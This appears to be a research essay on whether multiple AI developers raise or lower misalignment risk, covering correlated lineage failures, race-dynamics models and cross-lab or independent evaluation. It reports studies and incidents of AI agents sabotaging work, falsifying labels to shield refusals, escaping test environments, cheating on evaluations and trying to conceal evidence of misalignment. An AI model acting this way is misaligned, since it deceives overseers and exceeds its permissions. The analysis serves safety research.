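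The kind of misconduct also varies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in several simulations. One tested whether an AI agent that objects to an experiment at an AI laboratory would secretly sabotage the work. Another tested whether an agent would alter company records when the company's founder asked it to help conceal a suspicious payment. In a third, a model has to label transcripts in which another AI refused an order, and learns that the label "non-compliant" will help train such refusals out of future models. The researchers recorded how often it falsely labelled the transcripts "compliant".

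| Model | Secret sabotage | Altered records | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5% | 85% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 5% | 74% |

A model that alters records for a dishonest user is obeying a bad request, so that column is weaker evidence of a model's own goals than the other two. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these rates. They ran the first two simulations only 20 times per model and searched harder for failures in some models than in others. The transcripts in the labelling test involved causes that Claude models tend to support, such as refusing to help with mass surveillance, and other models might give false labels to support different ones.

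Still, all five Claude models tested with this wording often gave false labels, at rates from 62 to 86 per cent. When the researchers said that "compliant" would be the label used to discourage such behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74 to 3 per cent, so the model was evidently acting on the label's consequences. The same unwanted motive in five related models is some evidence that models in a lineage fail together. But a developer can also correct a flaw between generations, as Anthropic may have done between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

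Similar failures have also occurred outside simulations. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic then found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. Security tests involve instructing models to break into systems, so the failures may be due to the tests as much as the models.

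METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has looked for a common risk inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This is a judgement about what such agents might do in the industry in general.

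The comparisons show that the same broad failures recur across developers, but their frequency and form differ a lot, so failures in today's lineages are partly correlated.

### What if lineages sometimes share a draw?

Suppose that with probability r, all N lineages share a single draw, so that either all of them are misaligned or none is. Otherwise they draw separately. Each lineage still has a chance p of being misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is then

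rp + (1 − r)[1 − (1 − p)^N],

and the chance that all of them are is

rp + (1 − r)p^N.

In this model, r is also the statistical correlation between any two lineages. The results below are for three lineages and p = 0.2.

| r | At least one misaligned | All misaligned | Some aligned, some misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0.8% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 6% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 15% | 12% |
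| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Correlation weakens both arguments. At r = 0.5, the risk falls from 49 to 34 per cent for a pessimist who thinks that any misaligned lineage is enough for a catastrophe, and rises from 0.8 to 10 per cent for an optimist who thinks that one aligned lineage can protect everyone. Both estimates are closer to the 20 per cent risk from a single project, so both people have less reason to care how many developers there are.

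Correlation doesn't change which side is right. Three lineages are safer than one only if the aligned developers prevent catastrophe in more than 60 per cent of the mixed cases, the same threshold as with independent draws. When the lineages share a draw, three are as dangerous as one, so the comparison depends only on the cases in which they draw separately.

Correlation limits how far adding developers can lower the chance that every lineage is misaligned. With r at 0.5 and p at 0.2, that chance never falls below 10 per cent, even with a hundred developers.

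Lineages' failures can be correlated even if developers share no data, staff or methods, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose each lineage has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned if alignment is easy and an 80 per cent chance if it is hard, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it is easy. Each lineage's overall chance of being misaligned is still 20 per cent. With three lineages that are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 31 per cent and the chance that all are is 10 per cent, almost the same as in the shared-draw model at r = 0.5. But here the optimist's case keeps improving as developers are added. With ten lineages, the chance that all are misaligned falls to about 2 per cent, because each new developer has some chance of success even if alignment is hard.

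No study has measured r for severe misalignment, and it probably varies by flaw. It would be high for a defect in a training method that everyone uses and low for a reckless decision by one company's management. Distillation raises r over time, particularly among developers of open-weight models.

A higher r can be worth accepting if it comes with a lower p. For example, three developers whose lineages fail independently might adopt the same improved alignment method, which halves p from 20 to 10 per cent but makes their lineages either all aligned or all misaligned. The chance that at least one lineage is misaligned falls from 49 to 10 per cent, while the chance that all are rises from 0.8 to 10 per cent. Sharing the method therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe unless aligned lineages would otherwise prevent it in more than about 81 per cent of the cases where only some lineages are misaligned.

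## Does having more competitors make each developer less careful?

The calculations so far assume that p, the chance that a lineage is misaligned, stays the same however many developers there are. Pessimists expect p to rise with the number of developers, because competition gives each one a reason to hurry. If they are right, a new developer can do harm even if its own system is aligned, because its presence makes the others less careful.

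Every frontier developer has rivals today, so nobody can measure how careful one would be without them. The evidence consists of mathematical models of self-interested developers and a few laboratory games. Both mostly concern the period before any system is capable of takeover, when developers are deciding how fast to move and how much to spend on safety.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the losers' AIs have no effect.

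The number m measures the importance of capability. If m is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety, but if m is small, a reckless team can beat a much more skilled one. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

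Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so the expected benefit is dse/m. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which is d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the cost, at s = m/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore

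1 − m/(en),

or zero if m is at least en. With m and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five.

This increase comes entirely from each team being less careful. Extra teams don't add extra chances of catastrophe, because only the winning team's AI counts. In a crowded race, a team will probably lose, so its own recklessness will probably never cause a catastrophe, but cutting corners still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would in a smaller race. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams here, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as safe as two with an enmity of 1.

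The results are less one-sided if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Weak teams then take risks to catch up, while strong teams can be careful. Adding teams makes every team less careful, but it also makes the winner more likely to be a strong team. The formulas give these risks for e = 0.5.

| Teams | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 63% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 68% | 3.1% |
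| 5 | 72% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 78% | 12.5% |

Armstrong and colleagues compared two teams with five and noted that five is safer when capability matters enough. This exception is narrow. At m = 4, the risk is lowest with three or four teams, and it is more than twice as high with seven teams as with two.

In a third version, every team knows every team's capability, so the leader worries only about the runner-up and takes more risks the closer the runner-up is. More teams mean smaller gaps, so the risk always rises with the number of teams. The risk is also higher than when no team knows any capability, including its own. With two teams, m = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if no team knows any capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. Developers today are closest to the public version because they can read one another's benchmark scores,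 though they can still hide their newest models.

### Does a loser's recklessness matter?

The economist Mattias Polborn reached a different conclusion about the effect of adding developers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Developers in this model also trade safety for strength, but a catastrophe happens if any of them goes beyond an unknown safe limit, whether or not it wins. A lone developer is the most careful. Two competitors are the most reckless, and adding more makes each one somewhat more careful, provided that developers value winning much less than avoiding catastrophe.

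With N equal developers, each one's gain from slightly loosening its restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N². That fraction is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a race among many. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the added danger from loosening restrictions also shrinks as developers are added, since a team that will probably lose will probably do no damage. It hardly shrinks in Polborn's model, where a developer that loosens its restrictions further than the rest endangers everyone even if it loses.

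This is a problem for pessimists who also use the urn argument. If any misaligned lineage can cause a catastrophe, the developers that lose the race matter too, and a fourth or fifth competitor should raise p less than the older model suggests. However, Polborn also found that all the developers end up as reckless as the one that most wants to win. A newcomer therefore makes the others more careful only if it is no more reckless than they are, and with more newcomers, it is more likely that at least one is more reckless.

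### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if somebody builds it. Adding firms in this model corresponds to a government breaking up the existing developers and dividing their compute.

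They also found that the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, yet the firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work as well as move faster. Adding a cautious public developer can also improve outcomes in some versions of the model, partly by encouraging private firms to slow down.

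### Why three labs would race

Most new companies don't take their chips from an existing pool, so it may be more realistic to model each one as bringing its own compute. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this kind of growth over a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5 per cent of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers.

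Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer running dangerous systems. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) from one more month of delay.

Two incentives make labs move faster than they would under a common rule. The first is what Gan calls the *hazard externality*. A catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's future profits, but a lab deciding whether to hurry counts only its own losses. With N equal labs, it ignores all but 1/N of the harm. The second is a contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. Gan sets the strength of this effect, k, at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

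Suppose one lab considers a month's delay. The benefit it counts is V/N. The delay costs it r, the monthly rate at which it discounts future profits (not the correlation between lineages, for which r stood earlier). It also costs k(N − 1)π/N in worse odds of winning, where π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value at the end of the period. Multiplying both sides by N shows that the lab accepts the delay only if V is at least

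Nr + k(N − 1)π.

Gan calls this the *hurdle*. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together and none falls behind, so the hurdle is only r. With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent a month and π at 0.5, a racing lab's hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule, and almost all of it comes from the contest. The hurdle is 5.0 per cent with two labs and 10.6 per cent with four. With more labs, the prize is a smaller share of the total, but each lab has more rivals to take it from.

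| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures depend on assumed inputs. Two of those inputs, the 75 per cent risk for three labs and the 18 months, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose k to produce that result. Only the other rows are predictions, and they change with the inputs. If the contest were half as sensitive to speed, three labs would have a 49 per cent risk. If the danger at full speed were 25 per cent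 instead of 75, a common rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller gain. If takeoff took less than about 13 months, no value of k would make labs choose the assumed speed.

The measured importance of the prize also depends on the order in which the incentives are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent. Each incentive is fairly weak alone, and most of the damage comes from the two acting together.

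In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so extra labs raise the risk only by racing harder. In another version, each lab adds a fixed hazard, as in the urn argument. With the same inputs, the hurdle is 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each lab is most reckless when there are three, which is close to Polborn's result. Total risk still rose with each lab Gan added, up to five, because more labs were creating hazards.

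### What would slow the labs down?

In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone reduces the risk by only about a quarter as much as the common rule would. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Requiring more safety work helps, but the labs offset some of the benefit by going faster. When every lab must spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, labs raise their capability research to the maximum of 75 per cent, and the risk is 54 per cent. Audits like those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would likewise leave the reward for speed in place.

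That reward would disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because all of them would advance together. Each lab's research would also speed up the whole industry, so in deciding how much to do, the lab would weigh the full hazard against the benefit of finishing sooner. Gan shows that the labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

This requires labs to publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to race with it. Foreign developers could also use the published findings. Sharing everything would make lineages more alike and so more likely to fail together, a drawback that the model leaves out.

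### Can rivals sustain a pause?

A developer might slow down voluntarily if it expected its rivals to do the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, each of which can advance its AI at any speed up to 1 and change that speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading AI stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's AI improves.

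The firms race if the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β). If it is above (1 − g)α, they can keep pace with safety research, and all-out racing is no longer stable because a leader would gain by easing off. Between these cutoffs (0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1), both behaviours are stable. Both firms would earn more in this range if they held back together, but a firm does better by racing if its rival will race regardless.

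Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, and so does faster safety research. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can develop a model internally for some time before its rival sees it can build a bigger lead by cheating. In much of the middle range, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had earlier studied firms that cannot resume once they stop. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop before a definite limit, and the proof also works for more than two firms. They may race until disaster if they detect a stop slowly enough, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

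These results differ from the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous because the teams in that model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to one another. Learning that a rival is close behind can only frighten them into being less careful. Firms that can watch and respond to one another over time can use information to reward restraint.

Most of this work involves only two firms, so it provides little direct evidence about the effect of adding a fifth. Trust probably gets harder as the number of developers grows, though. If each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of observing a pause, a developer with one rival can be 90 per cent confident that no rival will break it, but a developer with four rivals can be only 66 per cent confident. A developer that expects someone to break the pause has a reason to break it first, so suspicion can spread.

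### Race games with people and language models

People don't always behave as economic models predict, and experimenters have begun to test the models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a large prize, but might lose everything if they had played unsafely. The chance of losing everything grew with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

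The researchers predicted, before collecting the data, that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, people were more likely to play unsafely if their opponent had just done so. The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. That effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other.

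The experiment supports the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors, but it doesn't show that having more competitors makes it worse, because every race had two players. Unsafe players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a misaligned AI could harm everyone. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful because others would share the harm.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to language models and extended it to up to five players. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of unsafe moves was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

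The models may not have understood the game well. The researchers checked this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and rather old model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Renaming the moves could also change what it did. Even a model that played perfectly would not show how a company's executives behave.

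### Can competition make developers more careful?

Optimists hope for a *race to the top*, in which developers compete to be the safest. One company's good practices might pressure the others. Customers might also reward a trustworthy product, as Davidson suggested, though only for safety they can see.

Competition can also lead firms to delay a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately first. If the first to release gains a large advantage, both may release too early. But if testing reveals little, each may hold back and let the other find out whether the technology is safe. The economists regard this as a fault because the firms can wait too long.

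They also found that firms with similar technologies are more likely to release too early. An early release gains market share only if the rival's product is also safe, because otherwise there is no rival to beat. When the technologies are similar, a firm whose own product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too. Correlated failure may therefore make developers less careful, as well as reducing the protection they give one another. In this model, however, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. Waiting for a rival to test a system would be much less useful if that system were capable of takeover.

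A developer might also lead by example. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits itself to caution, its rivals should slow down too because the race has become less intense. Gan found that this depends on the number of labs. When one of N labs shows a little restraint, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value that each surviving lab has without it. Otherwise, they speed up. With two labs, the prize is always large enough, but it must be worth more than 3 times that value with three labs and more than 15 times with five. Leading by example is therefore more promising with two or three developers than with many.

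### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think slowing down is hopeless often call the race a *prisoner's dilemma*, meaning that each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this. Suppose a side's payoff is W if it wins with an aligned AI, −W if its rival does, and −D if there is a catastrophe. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. One side's expected payoffs are then as follows.

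| | The rival pauses | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| It builds | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the rival pauses, building is better than pausing only if (1 − q)W > qD, or q < W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10 per cent. Above the cutoff, the race is a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic indicated that they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined, which fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma.

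A stag hunt can still go badly, because if the rival builds, building is always better. In this table, −qD is higher than −(1 − q)W − qD however large the catastrophe is, since it appears in both payoffs. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, obtains a similar result from a more elaborate model of a race already under way. Winner and loser suffer the same catastrophe, so the loss cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that restraint can be stable if misalignment is harmful enough. Their players choose before the race has started, whereas Tan's expect their rival to keep going. The two results are compatible and correspond to the two columns of the table.

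The cancellation depends on q being the same whether one side builds or both do, but the pessimistic argument is that a second competitor raises the risk. Suppose that q is 0.2 with one builder and 0.3 with two, and that D is nine times W. If the rival builds, a side's expected payoff is −2.7W if it also builds and −2.6W if it pauses. Pausing is also better if the rival pauses. A developer that believed these numbers should therefore pause even if its rival builds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues, on different grounds, that racing isn't in a developer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

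Many developers would reject those numbers. A company that considers itself unusually careful may think it lowers the risk by competing, because it might win instead of a less careful developer. If every developer believes this about itself, they can all justify racing, even though most of them will be wrong.

### How racing changes the containment threshold

These models leave out the optimists' main argument, that rivals can contain a misaligned system. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, nothing can stop the winner's AI once it goes wrong. Gan counts a loss of control at any lab as a catastrophe for all of them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* states in a footnote that nobody could use an aligned AI to defend against a misaligned one that came first. The models are therefore evidence about p, but they cannot show whether having more developers is dangerous overall.

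Their effect on the overall comparison can still be large. With p at 0.2, three lineages were safer than a lone project if the chance of containing each misaligned system was above about 64 per cent. If racing raises p to 0.3 for each of the three, while the lone project stays at 0.2 because it has no rivals, this break-even threshold rises to about 76 per cent. If racing raises p to 0.4, the threshold is 82 per cent. If competition made developers more careful and lowered p to 0.15, it would be 52 per cent.

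A single national project might also race against a foreign one. If that raised its p to 0.3, three domestic lineages with the same p would need a containment probability of about 63 per cent to be safer than the single project, slightly less than if nobody raced. Racing is a reason against having several developers only to the extent that a lone project would be under less pressure.

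## Can rivals find and expose each other's misaligned systems?

If each lineage has a one-in-five chance of being misaligned, three lineages are safer than one only if somebody contains at least about 64 per cent of the misaligned systems, and racing raises that figure. To contain a system, somebody must first notice that something is wrong with it. Optimists expect rival developers to notice many of these problems, because they understand frontier models and could win customers by exposing a competitor's misaligned model.

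A company could test a rival's model itself, or have its own model review the rival model's past actions for misconduct. Its researchers could also learn from a failure that a rival reports and fix the same flaw in their own model before it does damage. These methods need very different kinds of access, and different people benefit when someone publishes the results.

### Companies that test each other's models

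In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, which programmers use to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models because these would have interfered with the tests.

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models followed a developer's instructions better than all of OpenAI's models when a user tried to override them, though only slightly better than o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best on the tests for scheming, which is when a model secretly works against the people it serves. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic found no extreme misalignment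 in any model. It judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more likely than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests.

Each company therefore published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes the exercise hard to dismiss as marketing. But it produced few surprises. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though it welcomed some unfamiliar scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing.

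The exercise also covered only released models. A misaligned system could do serious harm before release, while its developer is using it internally, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Some of the tests were also a poor fit. To see whether users could talk Claude out of following its instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had devised to trip up particular earlier models. Claude may have other weaknesses that those conversations would not reveal.

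A rival can also lose its access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that, in the month the companies published their findings, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. That dispute was about product development, but it points to a lasting difficulty with safety testing, because deeper access also lets a rival learn more about how to build a competing model.

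Companies can test rivals' models that are already on sale without an agreement. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, for example, included models from several other developers. But university researchers can buy the same access, so a rival's only real advantages over them are its private tests, its money and its experience of how its own models go wrong.

Exposing a competitor also carries commercial risks, which weaken the motive to do it. A company that publicises a rival's dangerous flaw can expect the rival to examine that company's models just as closely, and a scandal could put customers off AI altogether. Two companies might come to criticise each other only mildly. Such restraint would be harder to maintain among four or five, which is one reason to think this check improves with more developers.

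### One lineage's model checking another's

People cannot review everything AI agents do. After discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

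Claude was therefore checking Claude, and a reviewer from the same lineage may share the attitudes that led to the misconduct. There is some evidence for this in the labelling test by Lynch and colleagues, which asked models to judge another AI's transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8 gave false labels far more often than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a reviewer from another lineage would have been much more reliable for that task.

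To use such a reviewer, the developer would have to pass millions of internal transcripts to a competitor's model. It could keep the transcripts private by running an open-weight model on its own computers instead, but that model would be some months behind the frontier. The developer gets most of the benefit from this kind of check whether or not it publishes anything, so it has a reason to do it even if nobody is watching.

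A second model lineage helps less if it misses the same things as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of serious incidents. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of incidents get past both. If they share the same blind spots half the time and are otherwise independent, 5.5 per cent do. Models from different developers do make many of the same errors, and Goel and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to give higher scores to models similar to itself. Automatic graders can also make simpler mistakes. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude was about level with o3 once the researchers allowed for the grader's errors.

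Adding reviewers can make each of them less diligent. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of AI agents sometimes act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. These agents were colleagues with a job to finish, so an auditor from outside the team might be stricter. Still, the result suggests giving one model clear responsibility for the audit, and it is evidence against the idea that a group of different AIs will police one another.

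### Learning from another developer's failure

A company can learn from a rival's failure without access to the rival's models if it has an honest account of what happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how a model trained for long tasks had misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring. Any other company training such models could then check for the same problems.

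Anthropic reported its own security incidents nine days after OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic to check its records, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents, and another reported by the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults could easily arise in other developers' models.

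A company that publishes reports of its own model's failures embarrasses itself, while most of the benefit goes to rivals and the public. It may have little choice when the model has broken into someone else's computers, because it has to notify the victims. A failure confined to the company's own systems would be much easier to keep quiet, and an early sign of a misaligned goal might well be of that kind.

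Correlated failure weakens most of the protection that rivals offer, but it helps developers learn from each other's failures, because a lesson is useful to others only if their model lineages have the same flaw. They also have to hear about it in time. Anthropic didn't discover its fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, until August. The leading developers are only a few months apart, so a warning that takes seven months will often arrive after the others have built equally capable systems. If the first failure is itself a takeover, no one will be able to use the lesson.

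A single project can also learn from its own mistakes. Three developers try a wider range of methods, so they discover more of the ways training can go wrong, but they do so by making more mistakes.

### Outside assessors see more than rivals do

Much of this checking doesn't require a rival developer. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could read the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) from four developers' best internal models. The four developers probably wouldn't show a competitor that much.

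METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the model's raw reasoning, a version with some safeguards removed, and information about incidents inside the company. In METR's standard set-up, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested, so much that its ability was hard to measure. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A rival testing the released product would have been unlikely to see these attempts.

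In October, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They thought the company's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

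Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

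Access of this kind lets an assessor compare a company's public and private statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

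Even preparing material for an outsider can help a developer find problems. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth incident while gathering material to share with METR.

Competition limits what these assessors can tell everyone else, because a company with more rivals, or closer ones, has more reason to redact evidence from their reports. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

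METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that they are too close socially to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned the public against treating that evaluation as formal oversight. However, METR has publicly criticised a developer it works with. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A rival developer wouldn't have the social ties Gyges describes, but it would have a financial interest in a bad result and far less access.

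### Tests that models recognise

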